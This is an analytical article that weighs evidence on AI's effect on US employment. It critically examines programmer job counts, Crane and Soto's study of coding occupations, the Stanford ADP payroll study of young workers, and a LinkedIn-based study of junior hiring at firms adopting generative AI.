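The United States has had no comparable announcement about programmers. The CPS last changed its occupation codes in 2020, when it adopted codes based on the 2018 classification, and that was too early to explain the 27.5% fall. The comparison with 1980 is less secure because officials have issued three new editions of the classification since then and the number of detailed occupations has grown, so people whom an older edition would have called programmers may now have other codes.

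### Programmers since 2000

The Bureau's figures for full-time employees leave out the self-employed and part-time workers, so they don't match the Post's series exactly, but they put the fall in context.

| Year | Programmers employed full time |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 |
| 2007 | 485,000 |
| 2021 | 387,000 |
| 2022 | 422,000 |
| 2023 | 375,000 |
| 2024 | 325,000 |
| 2025 | 352,000 |

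The number of programmer jobs fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024, but 2022 was a high point. It then rose by 8% in 2025, to 9% below its 2021 level. Earlier figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show a 29% drop between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com boom, a drop that AI couldn't have caused. Data USA's *Computer programmers* also shows a fall of 30%, from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024, though the site mislabels this as an annual rate. So the long decline is probably real, but it's much harder to tell how fast jobs fell over any two years.

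The Current Population Survey (CPS) reaches very few programmers. It samples about 60,000 households a month, for a labour force of 171 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation* puts 389,000 programmers in that labour force in 2025, which probably means fewer than 200 in the sample. Chance alone would typically move a monthly count that small by 7% or 8%. Averaging over 12 months reduces this noise, but by less than it would if the survey interviewed different households each month. Chance is unlikely to have produced the whole reported fall of 27.5%, but it could account for several percentage points of it.

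Programmers' unemployment rate was 2.2% in 2025, below the 3.3% for developers and for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. This doesn't look like an occupation in collapse, and it suggests that many former programmers found other work or left the labour force. But the evidence is thin, because the rate represents 8,000 unemployed people, or about four in a month's sample. The figures by occupation also leave out unemployed people who have never had a job.

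### Counting everyone who codes

Crane and Soto avoid having to separate programmers from developers by putting both in one group. O\*NET rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5, and they include every occupation that scores above 2.76. The resulting ten occupations employ about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of US employment. O\*NET has no rating for developers, and a model that predicted one from their listed tasks gave 2.28, below the cutoff, because the tasks are mostly about planning and meeting clients. Crane and Soto set the score to 4 after reading how developers describe their work.

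Employment in the coding group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and kept growing afterwards, but only by about 1% a year. These estimates use the Current Population Survey (CPS), scaled so that total employment matches the survey of employers.

Some of the slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders. To remove this, Crane and Soto calculate how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries:

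Predicted growth = Σ over industries *i* of s(i) × g(i)

where s(i) is the share of coders who work in industry *i* and g(i) is the growth of that industry's other jobs. Suppose 60% of coders work in software and 40% in banking, and other jobs grow by 2% in software and 1% in banking. The predicted growth is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6%. If coding jobs actually shrink by 1.4%, the remaining −3% is specific to coders.

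With this control, growth was about 3.2 points a year lower after ChatGPT's release. The control matters most in industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders. It cuts the estimated slowdown there from 6.2 points to 3.6, so industry conditions explain over two-fifths of it. Crane and Soto calculate that without the slowdown there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs after three years. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have filled those jobs will have found other work, and AI could also increase demand for labour elsewhere.

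The estimate depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto halve the group, programmers and developers make up about nine-tenths of what remains, and the slowdown shrinks from 3.2 points to a marginally significant 1.2. If they also leave out 2022 and 2023, growth is 1.7 points faster after ChatGPT's release. They say they chose the group carefully and don't necessarily expect the result to hold under a different definition. That is a fair objection to adding irrelevant occupations, but a less convincing one to a group made up almost entirely of programmers and developers.

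Leaving out developers, however, increases the slowdown to 4.2 points. Retitling would produce this pattern, because a programmer retitled as a developer would leave the group. AI would also produce it if it mainly replaced people who weren't developers.

Fewer people work under the label "computer programmer" than in 2022, and jobs involving code have grown much more slowly since then. But there is no good evidence that a quarter of the people who write code for a living lost their jobs.

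Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Retitling programmers as developers could explain at most about a quarter of that increase, because the number of full-time programmers fell by only 97,000 between 2022 and 2024.

Bessen argues that demand for software grows as it gets cheaper. Output per developer grew by 6% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades, but total software output grew even faster, so firms needed more developers. He warns that this can end, as it did with cloth. Cheaper cloth created jobs for more than a century, until people had all the cloth they wanted and further price cuts no longer increased sales much.

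Payroll records don't clearly support even the growth in developers. According to Slashdot's *The Rise and Fall of Software Developer Jobs*, ADP Research found that the United States had fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. But those records cover only ADP's clients, and their job codes are incomplete too.

### Offshoring and the end of the hiring boom

Offshoring fits the split between programmers and developers well, since work is easier to send abroad once someone has written the specification. Before ChatGPT existed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide described offshoring as an ongoing trend and projected a 10% fall in programmer jobs between 2020 and 2030. For 2023 to 2033, the Bureau projected a similar 9.6% fall in programmer jobs and 17.9% growth in developer jobs.

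But a 10% fall over a decade is about 2% over two years, far less than the reported 27.5%. Offshoring could explain most of the drop only if it had sped up greatly after 2022, and neither the career guide nor Crane and Soto's paper gives any evidence that it did. Their method can't rule out such a speed-up, because a firm that moves its coding abroad and keeps its other staff produces the same pattern as one that replaces coders with AI. They suggest offshoring as a possible reason the number of data entry keyers fell from the 1990s.

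The end of the hiring boom is a better explanation for the general slowdown. Employment in the industries that use the most coders grew by 4.7% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. Crane and Soto find that employment in these industries is now about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. In software publishing, growth fell from 10.4% a year to almost zero.

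Overhiring would explain why coders fell behind their colleagues in the same industries only if firms had hired too many coders in particular. The industry control wouldn't remove the effect of that correction. A 2022 change in US tax law is another possible cause that affects coders more than their colleagues. It made firms deduct research and development costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over several years instead of all at once. Studies disagree about whether this reduced spending.

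The timing is also ambiguous. A statistical test for breaks in the series dates the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, which would point to the end of the boom as the cause. Crane and Soto suspect that the test is mixing up the end of the pandemic with the later effect of AI. In their chart, the gap between actual and predicted coding jobs widens noticeably only in mid-2024, when many more firms were using AI than in 2022. AI plausibly caused part of the slowdown, but that part could be anywhere from small to most of the 3.2 points.

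### Losses that a broad group can hide

Grouping occupations avoids false job losses but can also hide real ones. If all of the missing 27.5% of programmers had lost their jobs to AI, Crane and Soto's coding group would have shrunk by only 2.1%, and five months of growth at the earlier rate would have made up the loss. The group contains almost as many miscellaneous physical scientists as programmers, so growth in their jobs could hide losses among programmers.

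An even broader occupational group would hide more of the differences between occupations. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations rose 5%, from 6.39 million in 2024 to 6.71 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. The two years aren't strictly comparable because the government shutdown meant there were no figures for October 2025. In 2025, the unemployment rate was 10.6% for web developers, 7.8% for web and digital interface designers and 7.1% for software testers, compared with 3.3% for the group as a whole.

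Each of these rates is based on only a few people, so they may be partly noise. But if many web developers are losing their jobs, Crane and Soto's data would barely show it. The data use occupation codes that stay consistent over time, and web developers share a code with computer scientists. About 2 million people have that code, and only 74,000 people were web developers in 2025. If half the web developers lost their jobs, employment under the code would fall by about 2%.

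Even a steady count for a single occupation can hide a loss. The number of US bank tellers stayed roughly flat for decades after 1980 while cash machines took over much of their work. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and each new one still needed a few tellers. Crane and Soto's method shows that there would have been far more tellers if their numbers had grown in line with the rest of banking.

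## The Stanford payroll study of young workers

Tracking one age group in one set of occupations takes far more records than a household survey collects. The CPS reaches between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages each month. The ADP sample includes 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 alone, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could look for job losses among beginners that would barely change an occupation's total. They released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025. The August 2026 version has data up to June 2026, a new headline figure, new ways of filling gaps in the records and more cautious conclusions.

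### The 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by GPT-4's 2023 beta scores and divide them into exposure quintiles. Each month, they count the full-time workers in each quintile by age group and compare each count with its November 2022 level.

The study finds no sign of widespread job losses among workers of all ages. Employment in the sample rose about 6% by June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed group had also grown 10%, every 100 jobs in 2022 would have become 110. Instead there were 89, about 19% fewer.

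About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations. The two most exposed quintiles had 57% of this age group's jobs, so losing 11% of them cut the group's employment by about 6%. Growth of 10% in the remaining 43% added back about 4%, so employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. Some young people who would have been hired into exposed occupations may have taken jobs in the others instead, which would widen the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the others.

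The other findings concern how the gap arose:

- It has widened, from 15% in the data for July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
- It comes from hiring. After 2022 the hiring rate for young workers fell further in exposed occupations, while the rate at which they left their employers fell at least as much there as elsewhere.
- The losses are largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and not in those where they mostly work with it.
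- Base pay has hardly diverged. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so firms could have cut those without the study detecting it.

The quintiles contain equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks the same kind of payroll records, the least exposed quintile had 6.4% of the sample's workers in November 2022 and the most exposed had 38.3%. The paper's regressions compare these two groups, so the comparison group is small and consists mostly of manual workers, such as cleaners and forklift drivers. The 19% figure has a broader comparison group.

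### Three headlines, two measures

Earlier versions of the paper had lower headline figures, which makes it look as if the gap grew by six points in under a year.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within the same firms |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within the same firms |
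| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed quintiles and the other three, across all firms |

The new measure gives 15% for July 2025, so the like-for-like increase is four points.

The first two headlines came from a regression that controls for whatever happens to each firm. For firm *f*, quintile *q* and month *t*, it models the number of young workers y as

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

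E is the expected value, α accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and β accounts for anything that raises or lowers employment of all a firm's young workers in a given month. γ is the remaining change in a quintile's employment relative to the least exposed quintile in the same firms.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a software firm has 80 exposed and 20 less exposed young workers, and a hospital has 20 exposed and 80 less exposed. The software firm cuts every kind of job by 20%, and the hospital expands every kind by 20%. Together they then have 88 exposed and 112 less exposed workers, a shortfall of 21% on the new measure. The within-firm gap is zero, because each firm changed both groups by the same percentage.

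If rising interest rates hurt the software firm, the within-firm estimate is better. But if the firm shrank because chatbots took its customers, β would absorb a real effect of AI. Neither measure is right in every case, so switching the headline estimate from one to the other is not a correction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler measure because it "requires no modeling choices". But it does require choosing where to split the quintiles, and the split falls between the third quintile, which grew about as much as the first, and the fourth, which shrank. They had already grouped the quintiles this way in the November 2025 version, though.

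The old headline figures also seem slightly too high for the regressions behind them. The November version reports a fall of 15 log points (0.15 in natural logarithms), which is a fall of 13.9%. The least exposed quintile is 16% higher relative to the most exposed one, so the 16% figure may come from converting in the wrong direction.

### From payslips to occupations

Using a balanced panel greatly changes the employment totals. Employment at the firms in the panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while all US payroll employment grew by 3.1%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, its employment fell by 3.7%. Part of this ten-point difference comes from keeping only the firms that survived. Some of the rest may come from clients switching to or from ADP, which doesn't change how many people they employ.

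Choosing surviving firms creates a gap between exposed and other occupations only if firms outside the panel hire differently. Suppose ten young programmers who would once have joined a firm in the panel go to a start-up founded in 2024. The panel would show ten fewer exposed jobs even though the country had lost none. This may be happening, since Americans have been starting businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. However, studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggest that start-ups built around AI employ few people, most of them senior.

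The balanced panel probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the pattern for young workers looks similar without it. In a second panel, which keeps only firms present since January 2018, growth in the most exposed quintile was 17.9 points below growth in the least exposed, compared with 19.3 points in the main panel. If firm survival were creating the gap, the gap should be larger in the second panel, which has the stricter survival rule.

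For the public version of the data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps firms with five years of records and moves that window forward every month, so two monthly releases cover slightly different sets of firms. Some of the movement between releases may come from this change in firms.

The missing job titles are a bigger problem, since they make up about 30% of the total. Until the latest revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped everyone without a title. Now they fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there is none, the next recorded title. They conclude that the choice doesn't drive their findings.

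The Stanford study's method of filling gaps in the payroll data affects the size of the fall in young workers' employment, but not its direction. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment stood at 92% of its November 2022 level with the gaps left unfilled, 93% with gaps filled only from earlier months, and 88% with gaps also filled from later months. The study reports the last of these, a fall of 12%, which is one and a half times the 8% fall without any filling.

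Filling in missing job titles from later months could create a false decline, because the last month in the data has no later months. If an occupation has 100 young workers in 2022 and 90 in 2026, and a tenth of them lack a title in each year, counting only those with titles gives 90 and 81, which is the correct 10% fall. If the ten untitled workers from 2022 get titles later, filling backwards raises the 2022 count to 100. The nine untitled workers from 2026 have no later records, and if they are new hires they have no earlier ones either, so the 2026 count stays at 81 and the fall appears to be 19%.

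The 19% headline gap is more reliable than the 12% fall because it is a ratio. If filling in missing job titles backwards inflated the 2022 count by the same proportion in every group, the gap wouldn't change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that missing titles follow similar trends at all ages but differ more between industries, so the inflation may not be quite equal across groups. The old approach was also flawed, because the share of missing titles jumped in September and October 2025, and the 16% headline used data through September.

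To match the exposure scores to the older codes in the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had to merge some occupations. Coroners, for example, share a group with compliance officers and customs brokers, which puts them in the most exposed quintile.

Some of the occupation codes look wrong. The largest occupation in the most exposed quintile is chief executives, ahead of customer service representatives. In the middle quintile it is taxi drivers and chauffeurs, ahead of registered nurses. A sample of about 25,000 firms can hardly have more chief executives than customer service staff, so the chief executive code probably includes many other managers. Few of those managers will be under 26, and random mistakes would shrink the gap rather than create it. But the payroll records are confidential, so outsiders can't check how many young workers are miscoded.

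### What the revision did to the within-firm estimates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published the results of applying the original rules for selecting firms to the revised data. These rules kept firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month and, on average, about two in each quintile. A p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real difference.

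| Within-firm estimate, ages 22 to 25 | August 2025 version | Current data, same rules | Current data, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11.7 log points (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |
| Fourth quintile | −10.5 log points (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank by more than half and is no longer statistically significant under the original rules for selecting firms. The eleven additional months of data are unlikely to explain the change, since the raw gap widened over that period. The improved crosswalk and the filled-in codes are much more likely causes. In the November version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the results weren't sensitive to the firm selection rules, but that is no longer true for the most exposed quintile.

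A p-value of 0.26 on an estimate of −5.3 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −14 to +4, which includes the original −11.7. The estimate for the fourth quintile held up under every rule tested.

If AI were the cause and the scores ranked occupations correctly, employment should have fallen most in the most exposed quintile, but it fell about twice as far in the fourth. The fourth quintile's largest occupations are mostly managers and supervisors, the jobs for which exposure ratings from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude differ most. Those are the largest occupations across all ages, and the quintile's 22-year-olds are more likely to be hotel desk clerks or pharmacy technicians. Some of the fourth quintile's occupations may belong in the top one, and a revised crosswalk could easily move others between the two. The new headline result combines both quintiles, so at least moves between them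 don't affect it.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to such choices. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside their sample.

### Explanations that leave the gap in place

For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. They compare the most and least exposed quintiles, first without controls and then with controls for other features of the occupations. An estimate of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed.

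| Controls | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.193 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.174 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −0.152 | −0.185 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −0.173 | −0.171 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| Interest rates, remote work (postings) and degrees | −0.080 | −0.051 |

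The interest-rate control barely changes the results in the longer panel. Occupations more exposed to AI are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates, with a correlation of about −0.33. Construction jobs, for example, depend heavily on borrowing but have little exposure to AI.

This is useful but not conclusive evidence against the interest-rate explanation. The sensitivity measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. It may miss how the steep rises of 2022 affected software and professional firms. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that the measure is less detailed than the exposure scores and doesn't distinguish between age groups. If higher rates lead firms to stop hiring beginners in particular, the measure wouldn't pick that up.

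Accounting for remote work also leaves most of the gap in place, though a study of online career profiles reached a different conclusion. Most of the gap also remains when technology firms are excluded, which addresses much of the concern about over-hiring by tech companies and the 2022 tax change on research costs. In the panel that starts in 2021, the estimate is −0.193 overall, −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms.

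They also repeated the analysis with five other exposure scores, and with each one, young employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13%. These results amount to fewer than five independent confirmations, because three of the scores are versions of the Felten index, which closely tracks how cognitive a job is, and another, based on Copilot conversations, also tends to be higher for desk work. The five don't include Webb's patent-based score, the one that conflicts with the rest. The test shows that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's particular ratings, but it can't show that the scores measure AI exposure rather than desk work.

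### Education

Controlling for education cuts the estimate in the longer panel from −0.18 to −0.09, which is significant only at the 10% level. With all three controls, the estimate is −0.08, with a standard error of 0.057, and is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both the original estimate of −0.18 and zero.

One reading is that controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation removes part of AI's effect. Generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge that textbooks contain, and occupations that require a degree use a lot of that knowledge. If AI replaces people who have studied something but not yet practised it, the share of graduates is another measure of an occupation's exposure to AI.

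Random error in the exposure scores could fully explain why controlling for the graduate share halves the estimate, but only if that share is very closely related to true exposure. If a fifth of the variance in the scores is noise, the graduate share would have to account for five-sixths of the variance in true exposure. If half is noise, it would have to account for two-thirds. Both figures are high, given that GPT-4's scores share only about half their variation with an index of how cognitive a job is. Some of the reduction probably reflects something else that affected graduate jobs.

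The employment gap between young workers in more and less AI-exposed occupations may have causes other than AI. The pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Demand for graduates could also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Either would hurt exposed occupations more because more of their workers are graduates. The pandemic explanation is consistent with the gap continuing to widen. A 22-year-old in November 2022 was 19 or 20 when schools and campuses closed in March 2020, while a 22-year-old in June 2026 was 15 or 16. If lost schooling does more harm at 15 than at 19, each new group of job-seekers would do worse than the last.

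Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated graduate from non-graduate occupations. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. Where fewer than 30% do, it rose overall but fell in the most exposed occupations, and the gap was visible up to age 30. The first result suggests a problem with graduate jobs in general. Universities can't easily explain the second, since most people in those jobs never attended one.

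Both results have weaknesses. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so graduate jobs have no truly unexposed comparison group. Exposure scores also agree least about which desk jobs are more exposed than others, so a real effect could exist without appearing as a difference between quintiles. The second result has already changed between versions of the paper. In the November 2025 version, the gap among non-graduate jobs extended to age 40.

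The researchers tried to test the textbook-knowledge idea more directly by having a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score about 7,500 job titles for codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Young employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. But that link is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates, so it remains unclear whether codified knowledge or something else about occupations with many graduates explains the slower growth. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that result holds after the same control.

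Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education control as the two ends of a range. This is reasonable, although the smaller estimate, which includes the control, is uncertain. In the panel that starts in 2021, it is −0.059, with a standard error of 0.075.

### The pandemic and the start of the decline

The longer panel shows that the exposed and less exposed groups were already diverging before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because people with desk jobs could work through the lockdowns. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

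The reversal was complete by about November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates levelled off and then fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped when the reversal was complete. So they count only the part below the old baseline as a possible effect of AI.

This is a sensible way to deal with the boom, but it doesn't show any change of pace when ChatGPT arrived. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points from then until June 2026, or about 4.7 points a year. Extending the first period's trend in a straight line would have predicted slightly more than the whole later decline.

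There is no strong reason to extend the line. A boom that is running out should slow as it approaches the old level, and something must have kept the decline going after that. It could be AI or a cause that started before 2022 and that the boom had hidden, but we can't determine which from the arithmetic alone.

In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024 in the within-firm regression, which controls for each firm in each month. They conclude that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

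The later date makes an AI explanation more believable, because few firms had useful tools before mid-2023. But it also means that some of the 19% gap, which is measured from November 2022, opened before AI is likely to have mattered, though it is hard to say how much. The note predates the revised data, in which the within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile is much weaker.

### Evidence that points to AI

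The strongest evidence is the difference between age groups. In the longer panel, the estimate for the most exposed quintile is −0.179 at ages 22 to 25, −0.048 at 26 to 30 and −0.014 at 31 to 34. From 35 onwards it stays between −0.009 and +0.031, and none of the estimates above age 25 is significant. Whatever reduced young employment in these occupations had almost no effect on people in their forties doing the same jobs, whereas a general fall in demand for, say, accountants should have affected both groups.

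Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that a hiring freeze would also affect the youngest group most. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, which makes the number of young workers in those jobs especially dependent on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and unexposed jobs are more alike in how much they depend on new hires. This answer is fairly persuasive, though the sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is smaller and its counts fluctuate more.

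The Stanford study also compared types of AI use by putting three measures from Claude's records into one regression: automated use, use in which people get help, and total use. Only automated use predicted lower employment among the youngest workers. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use had 9.8 points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points less among those aged 26 to 30. Among workers in their forties, use in which people get help was associated with 2.4 points higher employment. Newer Claude records gave similar results.

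Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern, which makes it valuable evidence. Offshoring might explain it, because work that people can hand to a chatbot with a single instruction is often work that a firm could send abroad with a written brief. But employment also fell in exposed occupations that can't be done remotely, such as bank tellers, which suggests that offshoring isn't the full explanation. One weakness of the automation measure is that the same task can count as automated or not depending on which Claude product someone uses.

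Employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell about 19% in the group of states with the most Claude use per worker, and it fell least in the states with the least use. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but location could also explain it. The declines were larger in the West (21%) and the Northeast (13%) than in the Midwest (9%) and the South (7%), and those regions differ in more than their use of chatbots.

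Finally, the decline has lasted. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*. ADP Research reported that in June 2026 young employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, while in the least exposed jobs it was flat. In July the annual decline in highly exposed jobs was 3%, and it was the 34th month in a row with an annual decline, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. A decline that long is hard to dismiss as noise or a brief correction.

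The latest annual changes differ between men and women, however. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated in October, shows that young women's employment fell 5.4% over the year in the most exposed quintile and 3.6% in the least exposed. Young men's employment fell 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and rose 1.1% in the least exposed. Young women's recent losses are therefore not confined to exposed jobs, although women are more likely to work in them.

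The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in the ACS, while government employment records by age and industry show a broadly similar pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become more cautious about attributing the changes to AI as the data have accumulated. In November 2025 they described their results as early evidence "consistent with generative AI disproportionately impacting entry-level workers". In the August 2026 version they still call the results consistent with an effect of AI on entry-level jobs, but in the abstract they present the facts as descriptive indicators "rather than causal estimates". In an accompanying summary, they say they can't yet tell whether AI is causing these changes.

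A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. The ADP records don't allow this, because ADP removes firms' identities before sharing the data, so the researchers can't tell which employers use AI.

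## Online career profiles and the hiring of junior workers

Career profiles name the employer, so researchers can use them to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, which ADP's anonymised records don't allow. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The May 2026 version follows about 65 million US workers at 281,111 firms from 2015 to early 2025. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI began to fall relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower six quarters later, while senior employment showed no break.

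To identify firms that adopted generative AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 199 million job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They found at least one of these terms in 603,152 ads, then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that were for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into a firm's work. In the main comparison, a firm that ever posted one of these ads counts as an adopter for the whole study period. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the employment.

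As in the payroll records, the fall in junior employment comes from reduced hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter, and call this a reduction of about 80%. That percentage looks much too high, because they divide 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so 4 fewer out of 15 is a fall of a little over 25%.

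### Late and missing profiles

Many workers don't have a profile. Compared with official employment figures, Revelio's data have too many managers and computer specialists and too few people in food service, transport and production. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that this imbalance barely changed between 2021 and 2025, so it shouldn't create a trend by itself.

Delays are harder to deal with. An employer has to put a new worker on the payroll by the first payday, but a graduate may take months to add a first job to a profile, or may not create a profile until looking for a second job. In the invented example below, employers hire 1,000 graduates into junior jobs every year. Of each year's hires, 600 have recorded the job by the end of that year, 800 one year later, 900 two years later and 950 three years later. The other 50 never record it.

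| Year of hire | Actual junior hires | Recorded by the end of 2025 | Recorded by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | – | 600 |

A researcher who downloads the data at the end of 2025 sees junior hiring fall by 37% in three years, although actual hiring has not changed. In a second download a year later, the 2025 figure is 800 instead of 600, and the steepest drop has moved to 2026. A real fall would stay in the same year in every download.

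Profiles can also overstate employment, because people who lose a job may leave it listed while they look for another. A headcount based on profiles can therefore be too high or too low.

Hosseini and Lichtinger first downloaded the data in May 2025, only a few months after the last hires they study, and downloaded the job records again in April 2026 to catch late additions. The October 2025 version of their paper covered 62 million workers. That number has since grown by about 5%, even though the number of firms fell slightly. This growth is only a rough guide to the lag, because the sample of firms also changed. A direct measure would compare the number of hires recorded for the same quarter in each download, separately for junior and senior jobs.

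The main result held in the second download, by which time every job in the study had either ended at least a year earlier or been under way for at least a year. The decline also began three years before that download, so late profile updates are unlikely to explain it.

Newcomers may be missing from online career profiles for longer than a year or two. Between early 2020 and early 2025, the average time since a worker's first recorded job rose by 2.8 years. It would have risen by five years if nobody had joined or left, and hardly at all with a steady supply of newcomers. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the rise to the ageing of the workforce they observe. A real slump in hiring could contribute, but young people may also be creating profiles later or not at all. The rise was about the same at firms that adopted AI and at other firms, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But missing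 newcomers could make junior hiring look too weak in a study that adds up all the profiles.

### Estimating seniority

Most profiles don't state how senior a job is, so Revelio estimates it. The company calculates one score from the job title, employer and industry, another from the person's work history and a third from age. It averages the three and sorts the results into seven levels. Hosseini and Lichtinger count workers in the bottom two levels as junior, but few of them are beginners. On average, they started their first recorded job around ten years earlier.

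A change in job titles could also look like a change in hiring. If a firm starts calling its analysts "senior analysts", Revelio may move some of them up a level, and junior jobs disappear from the data although the work is the same. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether this happened more at adopters. The share of senior jobs with words such as "manager" or "director" in the title rose at adopters by only about 0.3 percentage points relative to other firms, from a base of roughly 70%. Junior workers' experience also changed in parallel at the two groups. Changes in titles therefore probably explain little of the 9% fall.

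### Which firms count as adopters

An ad for an AI specialist is an indirect sign that a firm uses AI. If employees use ChatGPT without a specialist to set it up, their firm counts as a non-adopter. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that this puts some affected firms in the comparison group, which pulls the estimate toward zero. The method can also wrongly count firms as adopters, because some of the ads came from firms that install AI for their clients, and a firm may advertise for a specialist and never hire one. Large firms post more ads, so they have more chances to post one that qualifies.

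A broader definition also counts a firm as an adopter if at least one worker's profile describes this kind of work. This raises the share of adopters from 3.7% to 13.6%, but the estimate stays at about 9%. If junior employment hadn't fallen at the added firms, the estimate should have dropped to around a quarter of its size. Juniors therefore seem to have fared about as badly at firms that had never advertised for a specialist. Unadvertised use of AI would explain this, but so would anything else that reduced junior employment at large firms with many office workers, because those firms are more likely to have a worker whose profile describes such work.

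A more serious bias arises if adopters were already changing whom they hired. For example, a software firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 might decide in late 2022 to recruit only experienced people. Its junior staff shrinks by 9% over the next year and a half. In 2024 it advertises for an engineer to connect a chatbot to its help desk. The main comparison treats the firm as an adopter from the start, so the whole 9% counts as an effect of AI.

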